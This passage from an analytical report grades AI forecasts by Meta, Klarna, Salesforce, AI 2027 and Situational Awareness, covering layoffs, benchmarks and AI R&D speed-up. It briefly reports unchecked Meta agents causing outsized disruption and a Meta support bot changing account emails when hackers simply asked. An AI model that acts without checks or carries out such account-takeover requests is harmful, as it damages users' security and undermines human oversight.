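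On the night of May 19, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, or 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. At the end of June it counted 75,472 employees, including about 8,000 who were leaving. Without them, its workforce was about 14% smaller than at the start of the year.

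### More code, few more features

In June, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. The two figures cover different work, and some of the internal changes may lead to features later. But one would expect this gap if code is no longer engineers' main constraint, as Zuckerberg had told Patel about the advertising experiments.

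These figures also show how ambitious a 60% cut was. If output per person rises by a fraction *g*, a team can shrink by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + *g*) and still produce as much as before. A 60% cut would therefore require each remaining person to produce two and a half times as much, a gain of 150%.

| Meta's figure | Gain | Cut that would leave output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Output per engineer | 30% | 23% |
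| Changes that reached users | 36% | 26% |
| Output of the heaviest AI users | 80% | 44% |
| Changes to internal platforms | 220% | 69% |

The figures for code changes are company totals. The table treats them as gains per person, which assumes that staff numbers stayed roughly steady over the year. Of the measures in the table, only the volume of internal code grew enough to justify cutting a team by 60%. The cut would have been too deep even if every engineer had matched the heaviest AI users.

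The extra code also caused trouble. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs about reliability as early as March. In April, according to The Next Web, an internal post warned that agents working without checks were causing disruption on a scale that people would be unlikely to cause. Serious technical failures and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%. In June hackers got into prominent Instagram accounts through Meta's new AI support bot. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to change the email address on an account.

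Agents were probably not responsible for all of this. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026), Orosz blamed Meta's leaders for wrecking a successful engineering culture, starting around April. Infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labeling, on top of the layoffs. Orosz also described teams that had lost the people who knew their systems best, and others that struggled after cuts of 30% to 40%. Meta's experience is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do in a well-run team, but better evidence about Project OT's assumption that much smaller teams would perform as well as before.

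### Why Zuckerberg cancelled the November cuts

Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind, but it found evidence for two explanations. By May, internal data suggested that agents were not producing the gains Meta had hoped for, and employees were in open revolt. Some investors were also asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI.

Zuckerberg's remarks support the first explanation. At a staff meeting in July, he said that agent development over "at least the last four months" had not accelerated as expected, so the disappointment began in about March. Marneedi (2026), in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*, quotes him as saying that executives were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code when they started planning in January and February. Marneedi, a blogger and a harsh critic of Meta, thinks its managers decide such things on "vibes". Those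 months would at least have been a bad time to extrapolate, because Meta's use of coding agents had just jumped in the last quarter of 2025.

The employee revolt had been building for just as long. In March, Reuters reported that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its workforce. Employees then learned that Meta would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents, and many concluded that they were training their own replacements. Some confronted Bosworth. In Meta's internal survey, favorable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%.

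The timing suggests that the revolt triggered the decision. Months of mediocre data rarely lead to a decision on the night before a layoff, but an executive facing furious employees would understandably not want to plan a second round. Meta's next steps were also aimed at its staff. It paused the tracking, let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams and improved office perks, and Zuckerberg said he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year.

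But the agents' performance probably mattered too. If they had already been doing the work of thousands of people, Zuckerberg would have had a much stronger reason to put up with employees' anger. The figures on features and incidents are better evidence about the technology than the cancellation, because a cancellation caused by angry employees would not show that agents had failed.

Zuckerberg has not given up on the idea. The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026) reported that he conceded agents were progressing slowly, but at the same meeting he predicted improvement within three to six months. In August, Bosworth told employees to stop using gains from AI as a reason to ask for time off. In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presented a new app for Facebook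 groups as the product of a whole new way of working. A new app is an easier case than Project OT, which would have left far fewer people to maintain systems that billions of people already use.

### Klarna's 700 support staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, had made a similar move in customer support two years before Project OT. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, that customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and that it resolved their requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

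The figure of 700 was not obviously exaggerated. If people had handled those conversations one at a time at 11 minutes each, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 full-time staff. Support workers often handle several chats at once, which would lower that number. But a count of conversations gives a question about a payment date the same weight as a fraud dispute, so an assistant can handle two-thirds of the chats and still leave people with most of the difficult ones.

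Klarna also stopped most hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left, from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. Outside contractors did much of the company's support work, so the figure of 700 doesn't mean that 700 Klarna employees lost their jobs.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that this had led to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for remote support work with flexible hours, starting with a very small pilot, so that customers could always speak to a person.

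Klarna kept the assistant, though many people took this as proof that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than in 2024. Klarna also went into 2026 with a renewed commitment to human support. Siemiatkowski had been right about how much routine work the assistant could do, but he had overestimated how far Klarna could cut back on staff without customers noticing.

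### Salesforce's engineers, agents and support staff

Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in December 2024 that the company would not add any software engineers in 2025, because AI had raised its engineers' productivity by more than 30%. He planned to hire more salespeople at the same time. The freeze was a decision as much as a forecast. Companies freeze hiring for many reasons, so even a complete freeze would not show that agents were doing the work of the engineers Salesforce did not hire.

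His claim about the number of agents was a forecast. When Salesforce launched Agentforce in September 2024, it announced a vision of "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. To reach that, its roughly 18,000 Agentforce deals would have had to produce an average of more than 55,000 agents each. Most companies don't have that many employees, although a large customer might count each copy of an agent separately.

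In a podcast released around the start of September 2025, Benioff said that Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads". Salesforce then explained that it had stopped filling some vacancies and had moved hundreds of people to jobs in areas such as sales and professional services. The support organization did shrink by about 4,000 jobs, but not all of them were lost through layoffs.

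The agent on Salesforce's own support site needed a lot of improvement before it handled its two million conversations. Those conversations are decent evidence that agents can answer many routine questions, but they don't show how customers with harder problems fared once there were 4,000 fewer people to help them. Salesforce also had a commercial reason to publicize the cut, because it was selling the same product to other companies.

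### Did AI cause the layoffs?

When a company blames AI for layoffs, it may mean that AI now does the work or that the company needs the money for AI. Meta called Project OT an effort to cut costs and redesign its teams, and in 2026 it planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure. Meta (2026) reports that its third-quarter costs were 68% higher than a year earlier, while revenue rose 26% and operating income fell 37%. But layoffs could cover only a small part of the planned spending. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $500,000 a year, cutting them would save $4 billion a year, or about 3% of the $130 billion.

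Executives also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, since doing so can please investors and avoid an admission that they hired too many people. Even so, employers attributed only about 55,000 of the 1.2 million US job cuts announced in 2025 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that September, 40% of service firms in its region used AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months.

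Economists have looked for effects that companies' explanations might miss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare occupations that AI can affect heavily with others. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, employment fell by 13% in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for changes that affected a whole company, such as falling sales, so a general slump at technology firms does not easily explain the result.

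This still doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Employment of young programmers began to drop in late 2022, just after interest rates had risen sharply and before coding agents were any good. Companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic may have stopped hiring, starting with beginners.

Broader studies found much smaller effects. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of jobs in the US economy had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and working hours. It found no significant effect on either in any of the 11 occupations studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. These results are compatible with the ADP study, because national averages can hide losses among a small group such as young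 programmers. All of these studies predate Meta's 2026 layoffs, and the Danish data mostly cover chatbots rather than agents.

In 2026 Altman, who had predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025, admitted that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level jobs than it had. His admission fits the evidence, although the head of an AI company has a motive to play down job losses when the public is worried about them. The most plausible effect of AI is on the hiring of beginners in a few occupations, and even there it is smaller than he expected.

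### Score entries

At none of the three companies is there good evidence that a large cut held without a loss of quality:

| Company | Could agents do the task? | Did the company cut staff? | Did quality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | They wrote much more code, but features grew far less | Yes, about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 | No, incidents rose and some teams struggled |
| Klarna | Yes, for most routine chats | Yes, mainly by not replacing people who left | No, by its chief executive's account in 2025 |
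| Salesforce | Yes, for many support questions | Yes, about 4,000 support jobs, partly through transfers | Unproven |

Zuckerberg's January 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that companies would have an AI equivalent to a mid-level engineer by the end of the year. On a generous reading, the AI only had to write code for well-specified tasks. AI could do this by late 2025, so the Brier score is 0.09 and the slippage ratio is at most 1. On a strict reading, the AI had to do the engineer's whole job. It could not do so by the end of 2025, which gives a Brier score of 0.49. That ability was still unproven in December 2026, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.9.

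Zuckerberg's April 2025 guess implied a 70% probability that AI would be writing most of the code for Meta's internal AI agents by October 2026. Meta has not published that share. If people wrote as much code for its internal platforms in 2026 as a year earlier, and agents wrote all the additional code, agents made about 69% of the changes. The claim is therefore probably true on a generous reading, which would give a Brier score of 0.09 and a ratio of no more than 1. On a strict reading, AI must also write better code than a very good engineer, which is unproven, and the rise in incidents is evidence against it. If the claim is false on that reading, the Brier score is 0.49 and the ratio is at least 1.1.

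Project OT has no Brier score because it was a private plan whose assumptions Meta never announced as a forecast. In July 2026, Zuckerberg predicted improvement within three to six months, so that prediction can't be judged wrong before January 2027.

In February 2024, Klarna claimed that its assistant was already doing the work of 700 support staff, which implied a probability of 90%. Measured by the number of conversations, the claim was true, for a Brier score of 0.01. If the assistant's work also had to be as good as the staff's, Siemiatkowski's later account suggests the claim was false, for a score of 0.81. The claim has no slippage ratio because its deadline was immediate.

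Salesforce's September 2024 goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025 is scored as a 50% prediction because the company called it a vision. Salesforce missed the goal, so the Brier score is 0.25, or 0.81 if the goal is read as a promise. If Salesforce was still short of a billion agents in December 2026, the slippage ratio is at least 1.8. Benioff's statement about hiring no engineers isn't scored because he controlled the outcome.

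## AI 2027 and Situational Awareness: scenarios with dates

Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg made their forecasts one or two at a time, often in interviews. Two widely read works from the same period set out sequences of dated events. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story in more detail, following an invented company, OpenBrain, whose agents automate programming early in 2027 and then take over AI research. Both works treat this prospect as dangerous, so they are optimistic only about how soon agents would succeed.

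### Grading a scenario by its pace

A grader can assess a scenario like this before its main events are due by measuring the pace of progress, which is the speed of real events as a share of the speed the scenario predicted. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will double every six months, from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year. If revenue is $20 billion after a year, the company has taken 12 months to reach a level the scenario predicted after six, so the pace is 50%. The slippage ratio is the inverse, in this case 2. A pace of 65% gives a slippage ratio of about 1.5.

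*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes the pace stays at 65%. But in the scenario, agents speed up the research that produces better agents, so a short delay in that step could lead to a much longer one later.

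The result also depends on the scale. In the invented case, revenue rose by $10 billion instead of the predicted $30 billion, so a grader who counted dollars instead of doublings would put the pace at 33%. Averaging different measures can also mislead. If revenue is on time and research is moving at 30% of the predicted speed, the average is 65%, which describes neither. Someone who wants to know when agents will automate research needs the 30% figure.

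### What AI 2027 expected of agents in 2025

AI 2027's predictions for mid-2025 were fairly modest. Companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents would struggle to attract many users. Specialized coding and research agents would get less attention, but they would begin to transform those fields and sometimes save people hours or days. Agents would often bungle tasks, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies would still use them.

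Most of this forecast came true. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months of its launch in July 2025, while coding agents won paying customers despite their mistakes. People who thought superhuman AI might be two years away described consumer agents more accurately than Weil, OpenAI's product chief.

### The authors' first grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. It found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged most of the others to be on pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. In the scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the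 AI Futures Project thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench without many of its unfair problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% as fast as predicted. (Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark.) By the end of the year the best score was 81%. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, progress since April was by then 38% as fast as predicted, twice the figure from four months earlier. The pace is too unstable to extrapolate to 2029.

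The overall figure of 65% also depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped their 15 measurable predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors had good reason to choose the method that made their scenario look less accurate, since a company can buy computers on schedule without getting the agents it hoped for.

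### Two answers for time horizons

The grading gave two very different figures for how fast coding time horizons were growing compared with the forecast. Both used the 80% time horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon that METR usually highlights. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' April 2025 forecasting model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. But the graph they had published contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

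Both figures describe the same measurements. The 1.04 is the better guide to whether the model captured the trend. The 0.66 is fairer for scoring the public forecast, because readers saw the graph. It gives a slippage ratio of about 1.5.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time for time horizons had fallen to about 135 days in 2025, from 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons on the new version were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months.

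Even that is slower than the curve behind *AI 2027*, which reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that models reached three hours in April. At tenfold a year, that becomes about 14 hours in December. Nobody could confirm a three-week horizon with METR's tasks, because it is far above their 16-hour limit. But on this measure, progress probably fell well behind the scenario during 2026, after keeping pace with it in 2025.

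### The August regrade and outside criticism

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them makes sense for estimating the current speed, because old deadlines contain little information about it. But the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated, since the two figures cover different predictions. Removing the poor SWE-bench result would have raised the average, and removing the computing predictions may have lowered it.

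The authors also reported new misses. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they thought AI had obviously become more prominent and the survey might be a poor measure.

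Like Kurzweil, the authors graded their own predictions. One reader of the February grading asked how they could assess OpenBrain's lead without naming the real company in front. The same reader objected that they had counted "frequently" updated models as a success without defining "frequently".

Outside graders faced similar choices. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 blog post, concluded that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. It credited Anthropic's Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, but the scenario's authors had recorded 74.5% for the same model. Readers objected that the higher scores came from running many attempts and picking the best. One calculated that even if such scores counted, progress was a third slower than predicted.

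The post and its readers also disagreed about OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 65% by August. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on October 3, but on a revised version of the test. The revision raised one Anthropic model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%, so the new version wasn't consistently easier or harder. Treating the two versions as equivalent is reasonable, but it adds several points of uncertainty when the predicted and actual scores differ by only five.

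A more important objection was that even a hardcore skeptic would probably have done almost as well at predicting a few months ahead. Another reader, who doubted the scenario, expected much the same as AI 2027 predicts until early 2027, when OpenBrain's agents in the scenario begin to do AI research with little human help. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence about which camp is right about 2027.

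Todd, who did not help write the scenario, called it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. His assessment is not fully independent, though, because he relied on the authors' own figure of 70% to 90%. His comparison of revenue is stronger evidence. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

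### A scenario faster than its authors expected

*AI 2027* is set on a faster timeline than some of its authors' median forecasts, the dates they thought were equally likely to prove too early or too late. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but not more likely than all later years combined. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them explained that Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement had moved to 2028 while they were writing. Others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

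A scenario that follows the most likely outcome at every step tends to predict events too early. Suppose AI research needs five breakthroughs in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. If each takes the more likely time, the total is ten months. But the chance of all five taking two months is only 8%, and the median total is 18 months. One of AI 2027's authors said they had worked partly this way, while also trying to keep the whole story plausible.

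A pace of 65% therefore wasn't far from what Kokotajlo expected. If we take his date as mid-2028 and the scenario's as mid-2027, he allowed 39 months for what the scenario covered in 27, a pace of 69%. This supports his judgment, but readers who took the title as the forecast got a less accurate one. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website to prevent this misunderstanding.

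### How much AI speeds up AI research

The rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up the development of better AI. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this speedup was the most important measure and pointed out that it had scored worst in the February grading, at 17%. Benchmark scores and data centers had raised the average. Todd's revenue figures were not yet available, but the newsletter acknowledged that revenue was doing better.

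Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% figure made the scenario look slower than it was. Suppose, for example, that forecasters think AI already makes research 1.3 times as fast and expect this to reach 1.5 times within a year. They later decide that it started at 1.1 and rose to 1.3. The increase is as large as predicted, but measured from the original starting point there has been no progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland had similarly lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their reply is fair as a point about speed, but it also means that they had misjudged what AI could already do when they wrote the scenario.

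They still had no direct measurement of the speed-up. METR's first trial with developers had found a slowdown, while surveys of AI companies' staff gave much higher figures. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that one such survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

In the August update, Kokotajlo nevertheless based a forecast on this kind of evidence. He estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that programmers would become dispensable when the speed-up reached 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is around May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2 times, the date would be a year later.

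METR published better evidence in November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI.

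The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, though METR has more reason to be impartial than Anthropic.

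In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives 1.3.

The speed-up of 1.7 is for overall progress, while the 1.9 that the scenario reached by the end of 2026 is for software research alone. Overall progress also comes from larger computers, which AI was not yet making much faster to build. If software research and larger computers normally contribute half each, software research has to run at 2.4 times its usual speed, more than the scenario's 1.9, to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

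### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The authors became more cautious during 2025, then less so in 2026. They also changed the milestones they forecast. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, and a "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research staff.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
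| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to the rapid improvement of coding agents over the previous three to five months. Part of the change was a matter of judgment, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

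METR's assessment caused the larger change in November. The authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If METR's central estimate is right, the authors had overcorrected, and the original scenario predicted the speed-up more accurately than their later forecasts did.

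Mowshowitz, whose 2023 forecasts about AutoGPT mostly held up, agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many forecasters were reacting to news they should have taken into account months earlier. The dates in the table support him, since a forecast that moves by years within a few months was probably too confident either before or after the change.

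### Situational Awareness after two years

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. He expected each to grow about threefold a year, so that effective compute would grow about tenfold. He also expected companies to turn chatbots into agents by giving them tools and teaching them to work on long projects. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027, which a company could train like a new employee, message on Slack and leave to work on a project for weeks. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by then.

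Aschenbrenner thought drop-in workers might affect the economy quite suddenly, because fitting weaker models into a business takes a lot of effort and drop-in workers might arrive before companies had made full use of those models. Even without such workers, OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of $100 billion a year by July 2026, as Todd reported, with agents that still needed supervision. But Aschenbrenner had roughly extrapolated that a single technology company would reach that level by about mid-2026.

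A year after the essays appeared, Nathan Delisle checked their arithmetic and found that effective compute was growing roughly as predicted. In March 2026, Jamie Harris found that models had met the expected benchmarks without the dramatic leap in quality that Aschenbrenner had described. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models.

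One prediction rated as on track was that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard cited a score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of office tasks from many professions. The score is strong evidence that AI can do tasks with clear instructions, but a drop-in worker also has to find out what needs doing and keep a project going when plans change. Office agents such as ChatGPT Work still needed supervision in July 2026.

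The scorecard left the claim about AI researchers open because no AI had shown that it could carry out research from start to finish. That objection has since weakened. By October 2026, as Todd noted, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. But AI research also requires choosing experiments and dividing scarce computing power among them, and OpenAI's automated research intern still worked under human direction in September 2026.

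### Score entries

*AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess", so each dated claim counts as "probably", or 70%, whether or not it came true. The overall slippage ratio implied by the February grading is about 1.5, and by the August grading 1.1 to 1.4.

In April 2025, *AI 2027* implied a 70% probability that by mid-2025 companies would be selling agents as personal assistants but struggling to find many users. This happened, so the Brier score is 0.09 and the slippage ratio is about 1.

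The scenario also implied a 70% probability that by mid-2025 coding agents would be making substantial changes on their own, sometimes saving people hours or days. On a generous reading, this was true, so the Brier score is 0.09 and the ratio is at most 1. On a strict reading, agents also had to function like employees. They did not do so by mid-2025, so the Brier score is 0.49. They had still not been shown to do so in December 2026, so the ratio is at least 4.

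In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The forecast implied a 70% probability and turned out to be false, so its Brier score is 0.49, or 0.81 if "will" counts as 90%. The best score was still 81% at the end of the year, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.8.

The forecast that an agent would score 65% on OSWorld by August 2025 also implied a 70% probability. It was wrong, which gives a Brier score of 0.49. An agent passed 65% on the revised test in early October, six months after the forecast instead of the predicted five, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 1.2.

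The scenario implied a 70% probability that the leading AI company would reach annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025. It did, so the Brier score is 0.09 and the ratio is no more than 1.

Three predictions from *AI 2027* are still unresolved: that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, that superhuman coding will arrive by March 2027, and that superintelligence will follow by the end of 2027.

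Aschenbrenner's June 2024 claim implied a 90% probability that AI would outpace college graduates by the end of 2026. On a generous reading, which covers only well-defined tasks, the prediction has already come true, with a Brier score of 0.01 and a slippage ratio of no more than 1. On a strict reading, which covers a graduate's whole job, it could still come true by the end of December.

*Situational Awareness* called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, which implied a 50% probability. It also predicted drop-in remote workers by about the same date, with an implied probability of 70%. Neither claim has been resolved yet, so neither has a Brier score or a slippage ratio.

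## Surveys and collections of graded predictions

Well-known predictions are a biased sample, since bold claims and spectacular failures attract the most attention. Surveys avoid this problem because the organizers choose their questions before anyone knows the answers and count every reply. The most useful survey for this period closed in January 2025, the month Altman wrote about agents joining the workforce. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025).

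### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter, and they were far from typical of the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most of the respondents expected rapid progress and feared it, and *AI 2027* presents the same view.

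The median forecast is the one in the middle, with half the respondents above it and half below:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
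| OSWorld: basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. Many respondents expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores, since evidence of hacking ability would invite scrutiny. They expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model had solved that many.

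OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who responded later had an easier job predicting that benchmark. Respondents guessed too low before the announcement and slightly too high after it.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. The three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought the correct figure to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

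Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result upwards, which may lower that average a little. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. These percentages come from hundreds of ranges but only six outcomes, so one surprising model could have changed them a lot.

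AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A status-quo forecast of 10% each time would have done worse, scoring 0.81.

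On the benchmark questions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the later group, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time. Epoch AI suggested that the groups might be hard to separate because someone can expect the same benchmark scores as an optimist but think they matter less for replacing workers.

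### Taylor's list of predictions

Jessica Taylor collects and grades AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 claims about 2025 and concluded that most had overestimated AI's progress. Ten were predictions of rapid advances, and none of those came fully true; the most accurate, about training methods, was partly correct. Taylor's own prediction, that models would still fail a certain kind of word puzzle, was wrong because it underestimated AI's progress. The skeptic Gary Marcus made the only correct claim.

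Ten failures out of ten is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks, because of a selection effect that Taylor pointed out. People who make notable predictions about the next year or so tend to expect AI to do something impressive, since those who expect a quiet year have little reason to post about it. Taylor also preferred specific, near-term claims, which are the easiest to grade and to get wrong.

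Respondents to AI Digest's survey were also unusually bullish, but they answered a fixed set of questions, and their typical forecast for benchmarks was close to the actual results. So Taylor's list is better evidence about which claims spread online than about how well people who expect fast progress can forecast.

One of the worst predictions on the list was about Manus, a general-purpose agent released in 2025. An anonymous X user wrote that with six more months of improvement, Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs.

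### Claims that fell due in 2026

Taylor also recorded claims made in 2025 about later years. Some of those that have since fallen due did much better.

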